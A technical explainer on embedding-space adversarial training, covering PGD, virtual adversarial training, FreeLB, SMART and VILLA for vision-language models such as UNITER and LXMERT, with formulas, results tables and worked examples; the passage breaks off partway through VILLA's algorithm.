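# Embedding-space adversarial training of vision-language models

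## Image-text transformers and adversarial training: the basics

Embedding-space adversarial training trains a neural network on slightly corrupted inputs. Inside the model, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each word piece or image region. At every training step, an algorithm searches for a small change to the embeddings that raises the model's error and adds it to them. The training step then adjusts the model's weights so that it gives the right answer despite the change. The older form of adversarial training changes the input itself, usually the pixels of an image.

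*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to vision-language models, which take an image and a text together and, for example, answer a question about the image. Their version, VILLA, raised accuracy on ordinary test data. From 2025, other researchers used embedding perturbations to defend multimodal chat models (language models that also accept images) against jailbreaks, which are inputs that extract answers the developers trained the model to refuse. A method that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for the other.

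### From a photograph to an answer

*Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that receives a photograph of people in a kitchen and the question "What room are they in?" The paper's way of handling images was the usual one in the vision-language models of 2019 and 2020.

The pixels go first to an object detector, a network that draws boxes around things in a picture and classifies them. Anderson and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, which works in two stages. First, a small network slides over an intermediate layer of an image network and proposes boxes that probably contain an object. The second stage takes the patch of that layer under each box, classifies it and tightens the box. They trained the detector on Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 densely annotated images, using 1,600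 object classes ("man", "tree", "sky") and 400 attribute classes.

For each box, the question-answering model receives a region feature, which is the average of the detector's internal activations over that box. This is a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the model never receives the class names. Anderson and colleagues kept up to 100 boxes per image and found that the top 36 worked almost as well. Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, used exactly 36 for every image, which saved computation because all images then had the same number of vectors. The kitchen photograph is now 36 vectors, or 73,728 numbers.

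Both teams froze the detector, keeping its weights fixed while they trained the model on top of it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) report in their survey, *Vision-and-Language Pretraining*, that most systems freeze the image module, the text module or both, because the modules are so large. Freezing the detector also lets researchers compute the region features once, store them, and train without processing the images again. However, training on region features, adversarial or otherwise, cannot make the frozen detector itself more robust.

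A tokenizer splits the question into word pieces. The model looks up a vector for each piece in a table and adds a second vector that encodes the piece's position in the sentence. The table has a finite number of rows, so a real sentence can only produce vectors from a finite set. Region features don't come from a fixed table, but they can only take values that the detector produces from some image.

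A transformer then combines the two sets of vectors. Each layer uses an operation called attention, which replaces every vector in a sequence with a weighted mixture of the others and computes the weights from the vectors themselves. Surveys classify the models of this period by where they begin mixing image and text.

*UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) is a single-stream model, which puts image regions and words into one sequence so they mix from the first layer on. It projects each region feature, together with seven numbers for the position and size of its box, to the same width as the word embeddings. An extra vector at the front of the sequence comes to summarize the image-text pair, and a small network on top of it scores each of 3,129 frequent answers. The model selects the answer with the highest score, such as "kitchen", and does not generate text. UNITER has a 12-layer version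 with 86 million parameters and a 24-layer version with 303 million.

Tan and Bansal's LXMERT has two streams, with nine layers that process only the words and five that process only the regions. Five more layers connect the streams by letting words and regions attend to each other. Chen and colleagues counted 183 million parameters in the model. In both designs, an algorithm can add perturbations in the same two places, the region features and the word embeddings, so the difference between the designs matters less for adversarial training than one might expect. Gan and colleagues applied VILLA to both models.

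Before either model answered questions, its developers pretrained it on millions of image-caption pairs. Vision-language models of this kind typically share three pretraining tasks:

- In masked language modeling, the training procedure hides some of the words (15% in UNITER and LXMERT) and the model predicts them from the remaining words and the image, as when only the picture settles that the missing word is "carrot".
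- In masked region modeling, the procedure replaces some region features with zeros and the model predicts what was there, either the feature itself or the detector's class for it.
- In image-text matching, the model classifies a picture and a sentence as a true pair or a random one.

Pretraining helps a great deal, raising the smaller UNITER's score on the VQA question-answering benchmark from 67.03 to 72.70 with the full pretraining recipe. The second phase, finetuning, continues training on labeled examples of one task, and these datasets can be small relative to the model. NLVR², a benchmark on which a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs, has about 107,000 sentences, while the larger UNITER has 303 million parameters. A model that large can overfit so few examples, and Gan and colleagues gave this risk as their reason for trying adversarial training.

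### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Image classifiers have a well-known weakness: a change too small for a person to notice can make them confidently wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defense against such changes as a single optimization problem. For a training set of $n$ examples it comes to this:

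$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents an attacker who chooses, for each input, the perturbation $\delta_i$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the examples. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

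The allowed set is nearly always a ball, which contains every perturbation whose size, measured by a norm, is at most a radius $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, so on images with color values from 0 to 255, a radius of 8 means that no value changes by more than 8. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. A person can judge whether a pixel radius is reasonable by looking at the perturbed image. This check is not possible in embedding space, for example when 0.1 is added to a region feature, and the same radius means different things in different models.

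Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it:

1. Start from the input plus a small random perturbation inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss fastest.
3. Take a small step that way. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this moves every pixel value by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
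4. If the result lies outside the ball, project it back to the nearest point inside, and repeat from step 2.

Projected gradient descent is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, and updated the weights on the perturbed images. The seven steps account for most of the computation, since each one takes a full forward and backward pass through the network.

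To test whether PGD comes close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around the same image. The runs ended in many different places, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients won't find anything much worse. It's good evidence about such attackers and about that ball. The formula doesn't cover perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$, a limit that matters for much of the later work on embedding perturbations.

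### Why robustness to pixel changes costs accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 95.2% to 87.3%, but the network then classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this tradeoff at several perturbation radii in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, using a network that reached 92.20% on clean images after ordinary training.

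| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Their explanation starts from a toy problem in which the label is +1 or −1. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are random noise whose average leans slightly toward the label. A classifier that averages these weak features is right more than 99% of the time, because the noise cancels out. If an attacker shifts every feature by twice the size of the lean, each weak feature leans just as slightly toward the wrong label, and the same classifier is right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that relies on the one strong feature withstands the attack, but its accuracy can't exceed 95%.

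Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict affects every classifier in the toy problem. Accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the error rate on clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack. More data doesn't help, since the conflict is in the distribution itself. They built the problem to contain the conflict, so for real photographs the theorem offers only a plausible mechanism, in which ordinary training makes models rely on many weak, fragile cues and adversarial training prevents this. The table is consistent with that mechanism but doesn't prove it.

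*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes a parallel argument about changing environments, where robust methods discourage the shortcut correlations that raise accuracy on one fixed distribution. No attacker chooses the change in that setting, so the paper supports the pixel case only by analogy.

There is an exception when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on few examples raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They suggest that scarce data leave the classifier underdetermined, and that requiring the same answer for nearby inputs then regularizes it, much as extra training data would. The gain shrank as they added examples and eventually became a loss. Finetuning a huge model on a modest dataset closely resembles the small-data case, so vision-language models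 may see a similar gain, though a result on digits can't establish that.

Gan and colleagues knew the usual drawback of adversarial training. They perturbed region features instead of pixels, explaining that they wanted to improve the final model's performance, not craft adversarial images.

### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

Write $g$ for the part of a model that turns an image $x$ into embeddings (the frozen detector, in UNITER) and $f$ for everything after it. Papers on "adversarial training" and "embeddings" may mean any of these:

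- (a) Perturbing embeddings. The algorithm searches for the worst $\delta$ in $L(f(g(x)+\delta),\, y)$. The pixels stay as they were, and $g$ needn't be trainable. VILLA does this, for word embeddings as well as region features.
- (b) Perturbing pixels while measuring the loss on embeddings. The algorithm searches for the worst $\delta$ in, for instance, $\lVert g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\rVert^2$, where $g_0$ is a fixed copy of the original image encoder. Training then changes $g$ until a perturbed image lands near the embedding of the clean one.
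- (c) Adding random noise to embeddings. The model trains on $L(f(g(x)+\eta),\, y)$ with $\eta$ drawn from a fixed distribution. There is no search and no gradient step, so the extra cost is almost nothing.

Perturbing pixels to increase a loss on the embeddings trains the model against changes a user can make to the input, while perturbing the embeddings directly trains it against an attacker who can alter its internal representations. The two methods would cover the same attacks only if every harmful pixel change moved the embeddings to a point inside the perturbation ball used in training. The objective doesn't ensure this, and the ball also contains points that no image produces.

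Random noise is useful mainly as a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so noise raises the loss far less than a PGD perturbation of the same length. If noise improves clean accuracy as much as PGD does, the search for the worst case did not produce the gain.

### Protection or regularization?

The central question about embedding-space adversarial training is whether it protects a model against attacks on its real inputs, pixels and words, or mainly regularizes it. Gan and colleagues say their objective uses adversarial training "as an effective regularization". Higher clean accuracy supports that claim but isn't evidence of protection. Testing protection requires attacking the trained model through pixels or words, preferably with full access to its weights and an attack adapted to the defense, and reporting how often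 the attack succeeds. Testing only with perturbed embeddings isn't enough, since the model was trained on exactly those. Both effects could also be present in one model, in which case it would be useful to measure how much of each a given perturbation radius produces.

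## 2016–2019: Perturbing word embeddings in text models

Researchers added adversarial perturbations to the embeddings of text models four years before Gan and colleagues did so in vision-language models. Text came first because the usual method, which makes small changes to the input, doesn't work on words. A pixel's color value can rise by 1 out of 255, and the gradient shows whether that raises the loss. But the standard encoding represents each word as a one-hot vector, a list with one position per vocabulary word that holds a 1 at the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. A small gradient step from the vector for "good" ends at a vector that stands for no word.

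An attacker can replace whole words instead, but must search for replacements that work. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, count $(n+1)^m$ versions of a sentence with $m$ words and $n$ candidate replacements for each, or about 3.7 quadrillion for 20 words and 5 candidates. Some of those versions also change the sentence's meaning, so the original label may be wrong for them. Perturbing embeddings avoids this search because they consist of real numbers, which a gradient step can move in any direction, but the resulting vector usually doesn't correspond to any word.

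The results from this period are outdated. They come from a recurrent network and the first BERT-style transformers, and the benchmark records date from 2019 or earlier. But VILLA later reused several of the techniques.

### A single gradient step on normalized embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time, to classify texts, for example movie reviews as positive or negative. Let $s$ be the embeddings of all the words in a text, laid end to end, $y$ the correct label and $\hat\theta$ the current weights. Their perturbation is

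$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}, \qquad g=\nabla_s \log p(y\mid s;\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $g$ points toward embeddings that make the correct label more probable, and the minus sign reverses it. Dividing by the length of $g$ keeps only its direction, so the perturbation always has length $\epsilon$. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus the loss at $s+r_{\text{adv}}$. The hat on $\hat\theta$ means that the weight update ignores how the perturbation depends on the weights.

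A fixed perturbation radius is meaningful only if the embeddings have a fixed scale, and training can change that scale. If the embeddings grow very large, a perturbation of length 5 hardly matters, and the model can resist it without learning anything useful. Goodfellow and two coauthors reported the same problem in hidden layers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Networks with unbounded hidden units responded to hidden-layer perturbations by making their activations very large, and the three concluded that perturbing the input was usually better.

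Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalizing the embeddings first. For each word $k$ they replaced the vector $v_k$ with

$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

where the mean and variance run over the vocabulary and weight each word by its frequency in the training data. The normalized vectors keep the same overall spread however large the raw ones become. Normalization did not improve accuracy by itself. On the IMDB movie reviews, the error rate without any perturbation was 7.39% with normalization and 7.33% without it.

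Miyato and colleagues noted that adversarial training can be a defense or a regularizer, and proposed their version "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier". They said it was not a defense because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. The second reason doesn't apply to anyone who runs their own copy of a model, since they can feed it any vector, but the first still holds for an attacker who can only type.

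### Virtual adversarial training

The perturbation above needs a correct label, and most text has none. Miyato and other coauthors had already dealt with this for general inputs in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that changes the model's own prediction most, whether or not the prediction is right. It measures the change with the KL divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Training then minimizes

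$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot\mid s;\hat\theta)\,\big\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid s+r_{\text{v-adv}};\theta)\,\big]$$

With no perturbation, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives the search no direction. The algorithm therefore adds a tiny random vector first and takes the gradient at that point, which approximates the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive. In the journal version, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) put the total computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training and presented the method as regularization.

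Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow tested both kinds of perturbation on five text datasets. The table gives the test error rates in percent.

| Training | IMDB (movie reviews) | Elec (product reviews) | RCV1 (news topics) | Rotten Tomatoes (review snippets) | DBpedia (Wikipedia categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39 | 6.24 | 7.40 | 17.9 | 0.90 |
| Random noise, labeled data | 7.20 | – | – | – | 0.85 |
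| Adversarial | 6.21 | 5.61 | 7.12 | 16.8 | 0.79 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91 | 5.54 | 7.05 | 19.1 | 0.76 |
| Both | 6.09 | 5.40 | 6.97 | 16.6 | – |

Random noise of a matched scale lowered the LSTM's error on IMDB by 0.19 points, while the adversarial perturbation lowered it by 1.18, so the gradient accounts for most of the gain. Applying the noise to unlabeled reviews as well brought the error down to 6.78%, giving about 40% of the improvement from virtual adversarial training. On DBpedia, noise achieved almost half of the adversarial gain, but that gain was only 0.11 points.

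Virtual adversarial training made results worse on Rotten Tomatoes, which has 9,596 labeled training sentences. The researchers added 7.9 million unlabeled sentences, and they suspect that the unlabeled loss overwhelmed the labeled one, so training favored consistent predictions over correct ones.

Adversarial training also changed the word embeddings. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbor of "good", because the model was pretrained to predict the next word and both words fit the same grammatical slots. After adversarial training, "bad" fell to 19th place. If two words with opposite meanings have similar embeddings, a small perturbation can turn a positive review into a negative one, so adversarial training pushes them apart. This may explain how robustness to embedding perturbations could improve a sentiment classifier on ordinary reviews.

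### Two steps of PGD, worked through

A single step assumes that the loss keeps rising in the initial gradient direction all the way to the edge of the ball. PGD recomputes the gradient along the way. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, wrote the PGD step for word embeddings as

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert_F}\right)$$

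Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $g(\delta_t)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the ball. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Euclidean length of the single vector made by joining all the word vectors end to end.

Suppose the input is one embedding with two numbers, the radius is 0.8, the step size is 0.5, and the perturbation starts at (0, 0).

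1. The gradient at the start has direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Half of that is (0.3, 0.4). Its length is 0.5, so it lies inside the ball and projection leaves it alone.
2. The gradient at the new point has direction (1, 0). Adding half of it gives (0.8, 0.4), whose length is about 0.894. That's outside the ball, so projection multiplies both numbers by 0.8/0.894 and gives about (0.72, 0.36).

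A single step of the full radius would have given (0.48, 0.64). This perturbation has the same length as the PGD result but points about 27 degrees away from it, because the gradient changed direction between the two steps. If the loss were linear, both methods would give the same perturbation.

Two-step PGD training needs three forward and backward passes per batch, two to find (0.72, 0.36) and one to compute the weight gradient there. This extra computation became a problem with BERT and RoBERTa, the transformers that dominated language benchmarks in 2019, because RoBERTa-large has 356 million parameters.

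### FreeLB: accumulating the gradients

Each backward pass in PGD can also produce the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost, and ordinary PGD training throws it away. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps it. For every batch it works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$, scaled so that its length can't exceed $\epsilon$.
2. Run one forward and backward pass on the perturbed embeddings, which gives a gradient for the weights and a gradient for the perturbation.
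3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total, without changing the weights.
4. Move the perturbation one PGD step uphill and project it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ passes, then update the weights once with the total.

In the two-dimensional example with $K=2$, FreeLB would average the weight gradients at (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.4). The loop also computes (0.72, 0.36) but doesn't use it to update the weights. Zhu and colleagues describe this as training on a batch $K$ times larger, in which each text appears with $K$ different perturbations.

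FreeLB used two or three steps on the tasks for which the paper lists settings. With two steps, half of the weight gradient comes from embeddings with only random noise added and half from embeddings after a single uphill step, so the training is gentler than the radius suggests. Gan and colleagues adopted both the gradient accumulation and the word-embedding perturbations for VILLA.

The "free" in the name comes from earlier work on images. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) repeated each batch $m$ times and used every backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. They divided the number of epochs by $m$, so the total compute stayed close to that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 with $m=8$, training took 785 minutes, against 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.82%, against 45.84% for PGD. Clean accuracy still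 fell from 95.01% to 85.96%. The method remains in use for images, as a baseline in *SORA* (2026) and as the source of the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

Zhu and colleagues objected that free adversarial training uses stale gradients, because it updates the weights between computing a perturbation and using it. FreeLB avoids this by holding the weights fixed for all $K$ steps. It needs $K$ passes per batch, which is less computation than PGD but more than ordinary training, which needs one pass.

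Dropout causes a similar mismatch. It switches off a random set of activations at every pass, so each step attacks a slightly different network. FreeLB uses the same random set for all $K$ steps. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this raised the median score from 87.14 to 88.13.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the method of *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), which saves computation by running the extra perturbation updates through the first layers only. It scored below FreeLB on every task they compared, including RTE (87.05), though the gaps were often no larger than the variation between runs.

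### SMART: penalizing changes in the prediction

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss on clean embeddings and added a penalty that works much like virtual adversarial training:

$$\mathcal{R}_s(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\tilde x_i-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

For classification, $\ell_s$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. SMART's penalty doesn't use the label, so when a model misclassifies a sentence, the penalty only discourages the prediction from changing at nearby points, and only the ordinary loss pushes the model toward the correct answer. FreeLB's loss pushes it toward the correct answer at nearby points as well.

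SMART's second component is a proximal term that penalizes each update for moving the model's predictions far from the predictions given by a running average of its earlier weights. It is meant to keep finetuning from destroying what the model learned in pretraining, and it involves no perturbation.

In SMART, Jiang and colleagues used one gradient step and a radius of $10^{-5}$ for each number in the embeddings. For a sentence of 50 word pieces in RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, the whole perturbation can be at most about 0.0023 long. FreeLB's radius on MNLI, a large sentence-inference task, was 0.2, nearly 90 times as large. Training with perturbations as small as SMART's seems unlikely to prepare a model for an attacker who replaces words.

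### The gains on GLUE

GLUE combines nine language-understanding tasks into an overall score. RoBERTa already scored 88.5 in 2019, above the human baseline of 87.1, which left little room for improvement. FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and, with an ensemble of seven models per task, that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The effect varied by task. With FreeLB, BERT-base rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE but lost 0.8 points on MRPC, a paraphrase task.

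Jiang and colleagues collected the development-set scores of all the methods for RoBERTa-large. The CoLA column, for a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, shows a correlation score, and the other three show accuracy.

| Finetuning method | MNLI (393,000 examples) | QNLI (108,000) | CoLA (8,500) | RTE (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 94.7 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
| PGD | 90.5 | 94.9 | 69.7 | 87.4 |
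| Free adversarial training | 90.0 | 94.7 | 68.8 | 86.7 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 95.0 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| SMART | 91.1 | 95.6 | 70.6 | 92.0 |

FreeLB gained most on the two small datasets, which fits the idea that the perturbations reduce overfitting, but scores on those datasets are also the noisiest. When Zhu and colleagues reran ordinary finetuning on RTE five times, the median was 85.61 with a standard deviation of 1.67, about as large as FreeLB's advantage in the table. They also chose the radius, step size and number of steps separately for each task, with radii from 0.15 to 0.6 on these GLUE tasks, and such tuning tends to inflate development scores. On CommonsenseQA, a separate question-answering benchmark, FreeLB beat their rerun of RoBERTa by 1.25 points on the development set, but it scored 72.2 on the test set, compared with a published 72.1 for RoBERTa.

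SMART's 92.0 on RTE needs similar caution because its large development-set lead did not carry over to the hidden test set. There, a single SMART model scored 87.9 and the FreeLB ensemble scored 88.7. This doesn't show that FreeLB is better, since an ensemble has an advantage over a single model.

SMART's ablation study is more useful for understanding regularization. With BERT-base on RTE, ordinary finetuning scored 63.5 and full SMART scored 71.2. Removing the adversarial penalty lowered the score to 70.8, and removing the proximal term left it at 71.2. Either component alone gave nearly the whole gain, so with 2,500 examples, finetuning apparently needed some regularization, but it mattered little whether that was adversarial. On MNLI, the adversarial penalty accounted for most of the gain. Ordinary finetuning scored 84.5, full SMART scored 85.6, and SMART without the penalty scored 84.8.

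### How far the robustness claims went

Zhu and colleagues said they were studying the effect of adversarial training on generalization instead of its security benefits. They did measure robustness in embedding space, by running a 2,000-step PGD attack on the embeddings of correctly classified examples and recording the largest increase in loss. FreeLB had the smallest median increase on all three tasks they tested, which they considered consistent with its better accuracy.

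Their own results fit poorly with the explanation that robustness in embedding space produced the accuracy gains. On CoLA, the PGD-trained model was about 20 times more sensitive to embedding perturbations than the ordinary one, yet it scored higher on clean data (70.84 against 69.91). On MRPC, FreeLB made the model much less sensitive but slightly less accurate (91.17 against 91.67). Sensitivity varied enormously between examples, so the medians are weak evidence either way.

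Zhu and colleagues also argued that an attacker in embedding space is "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, since embeddings can take values that no text produces. This is true if the attacker can move the embeddings any distance. But when perturbations are limited to a small ball, replacing one word can move its embedding far outside the ball, where the training does not guarantee robustness. In a later comparison on sentiment analysis, Altinisik and colleagues found that training on perturbed embeddings improved generalization, while training on perturbed text gave better robustness.

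Jiang and colleagues claimed robustness to adversarial attack based on results from ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult inference questions. SMART raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy on ANLI from 53.7% to 57.1% with the combined training data. Because the questions were fixed before SMART existed and no attacker adapted them to the trained model, this is good evidence of better performance on hard questions, but not of resistance to attack.

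## 2020: How VILLA perturbs region features and word embeddings

VILLA (Vision-and-Language Large-scale Adversarial training) extends FreeLB from sentences to image-text pairs. Chen Zhu, the first author of the FreeLB paper, and Zhe Gan worked on both projects. VILLA keeps FreeLB's loop, which accumulates weight gradients while searching for a perturbation, but it perturbs region features as well as word embeddings and adds two terms to the loss.

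### Where the perturbation enters

VILLA adds one perturbation to the region features and another to the word embeddings, but doesn't change the position information that UNITER attaches to each. In the kitchen photograph, a perturbation can make the stove's vector less stove-like, but it can't change the stove's location or the order of the words in the question. In FreeLB, which works on text, Zhu and colleagues also perturbed only the word-piece embeddings.

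Gan and colleagues write the perturbed image as $x_{img}+\delta_{img}$, and elsewhere in the VILLA paper $x_{img}$ stands for the image itself, but they add the perturbation to the detector's output. In the formulas below, $v$ stands for the region features and $w$ for the word embeddings.

With 36 regions, $\delta_v$ has 73,728 numbers. For a question of ten word pieces in the smaller UNITER, whose word embeddings have 768 numbers each, $\delta_w$ has 7,680. VILLA uses the same radius $\epsilon$ and step size for both, so the same maximum length is spread over about ten times as many numbers on the image side.

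VILLA also follows FreeLB in not normalizing the embeddings. Because VILLA trains the word embeddings, they could grow during training and make the perturbations less effective, which Miyato and colleagues used normalization to prevent. Gan and colleagues don't report whether this happened. The region features can't grow this way because the frozen detector fixes their scale.

### One modality at a time

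VILLA perturbs the image and the text in separate passes. One pass combines perturbed region features with the clean question, and the other combines the clean image with perturbed word embeddings. Gan and colleagues justify this only by citing the "distinct characteristics" of images and text.

Two NeurIPS reviewers of Gan and colleagues' paper asked what happens when region features and word embeddings are perturbed at the same time. A footnote in the published version reports that this performed similarly to perturbing one at a time, so the choice seems to matter little for clean accuracy. It could matter more for protection against attacks, because an attacker can change the picture and the question together, and VILLA's training doesn't include that case.

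### Why not pixels or words

Gan and colleagues had different reasons for not perturbing pixels and for not perturbing words. For images, they cite the usual loss of clean accuracy and note that the leading models already took detector features as input. They also call pixel perturbations "more rigid than fine-grained embedding perturbation", presumably meaning that a pixel change can affect the transformer only through the features the detector extracts.

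Perturbing pixels was also difficult in practice, which the VILLA paper mentions when explaining why it includes no attacks. The gradient has to run from the answer back through the transformer and then through the detector, and the paper describes doing this reliably as non-trivial. It would also take a lot of computation, because the detector would have to process the image again at every step of the search, and training could no longer use stored region features.

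Gan et al. considered it unclear how to change the words of a text while keeping its meaning. For example, if "What room are they in?" becomes "What mood are they in?", the original answer, "kitchen", is wrong. They cared only about how the training affected the final model, not whether a person could interpret the adversarial examples, so they perturbed the word embeddings, as FreeLB does.

Perturbing embeddings may still change an input's meaning. VILLA assumes that a perturbation with a small norm leaves the correct answer unchanged, but nobody can check this by eye. The assumption is plausible for very small perturbations, and the good results on clean data suggest that it did no harm.

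One reviewer asked for a comparison between embedding and pixel perturbations, but the published paper has no such experiment. Its results show that perturbing features can raise clean accuracy in these models, but they don't show that perturbing pixels would have lowered it.

### The training objective

VILLA minimizes the average of three parts over the training examples:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(v,w,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{std}(\theta)+\mathcal{R}_{at}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}_{kl}(\theta)\Big]$$

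The paper uses $\alpha$ for both the weight and the step size of the perturbation search. These are unrelated numbers with very different values, so this report writes the weight as $\lambda$ to avoid confusion.

The clean loss, $\mathcal{L}_{std}=L(f_\theta(v,w),y)$, is the ordinary cross-entropy on unperturbed data. It keeps the model accurate on the inputs it will receive in use. FreeLB as published has no such term, since even its starting point includes a random perturbation.

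The label-preserving adversarial loss trains the model to give the correct answer under the worst perturbation of either modality:

$$\mathcal{R}_{at}(\theta)=\max_{\lVert\delta_v\rVert_F\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(v+\delta_v,w),y\big)+\max_{\lVert\delta_w\rVert_F\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(v,w+\delta_w),y\big)$$

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, moved from pixels to embeddings and written once for each modality.

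The KL term compares the perturbed prediction with the clean one:

$$\mathcal{R}_{kl}(\theta)=\max_{\lVert\delta_v\rVert_F\le\epsilon}L_{kl}\big(f_\theta(v+\delta_v,w),f_\theta(v,w)\big)+\max_{\lVert\delta_w\rVert_F\le\epsilon}L_{kl}\big(f_\theta(v,w+\delta_w),f_\theta(v,w)\big)$$

Here $L_{kl}(p,q)=\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert p)$, the symmetric form that SMART also uses for classification. Gan and colleagues note that virtual adversarial training uses a similar technique.

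A small example shows what the KL term adds. VCR, short for Visual Commonsense Reasoning, is a benchmark with four possible answers to each question about a scene. Suppose the model gives the four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 on the clean input, and the first answer is correct. Consider two perturbations that both lower the correct answer to 0.50:

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Symmetric KL from the clean prediction |
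|---|---|---|
| Clean: 0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.357 | 0 |
| Perturbed: 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.206 |
| Perturbed: 0.50, 0.20, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.389 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so it gives the two perturbed predictions the same loss. The KL term penalizes the last one almost twice as much as the other, because that prediction gives substantial probability to an answer that had almost none before the perturbation. The model therefore learns to keep its whole distribution over the answers stable, including how it ranks the wrong ones.

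Like SMART's penalty, the KL term doesn't use the label, so when the model gets an example wrong, only the cross-entropy terms push it toward the correct answer.

Gan and colleagues credit the KL term for VILLA's advantage over FreeLB. But going by the published formulas, the two methods also differ in the clean loss, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the KL term.

### The algorithm, line by line

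The training loop has 17 lines as printed. The first three initialize the weights and start the loops over epochs and batches. For each batch, the algorithm then does the following:

- **Line 4** draws a random starting perturbation for each modality, $\delta_0=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_\delta}}U(-\epsilon,\epsilon)$, and sets the accumulated weight gradient to zero. $U(-\epsilon,\epsilon)$ gives every number a random value between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and $N_\delta$ is how many numbers there are. Dividing by the square root guarantees a total length of at most $\epsilon$. For vectors this long, the length is nearly always close to $0.58\,\epsilon$.
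- **Lines 5 to 7** start the $K$ steps of the search. In each, the algorithm computes the gradient of the full training loss with respect to the weights at the current perturbations, and adds $1/K$ of it to the running total.
- **Line 9** computes the model's prediction on the clean input, which the KL term needs for comparison.
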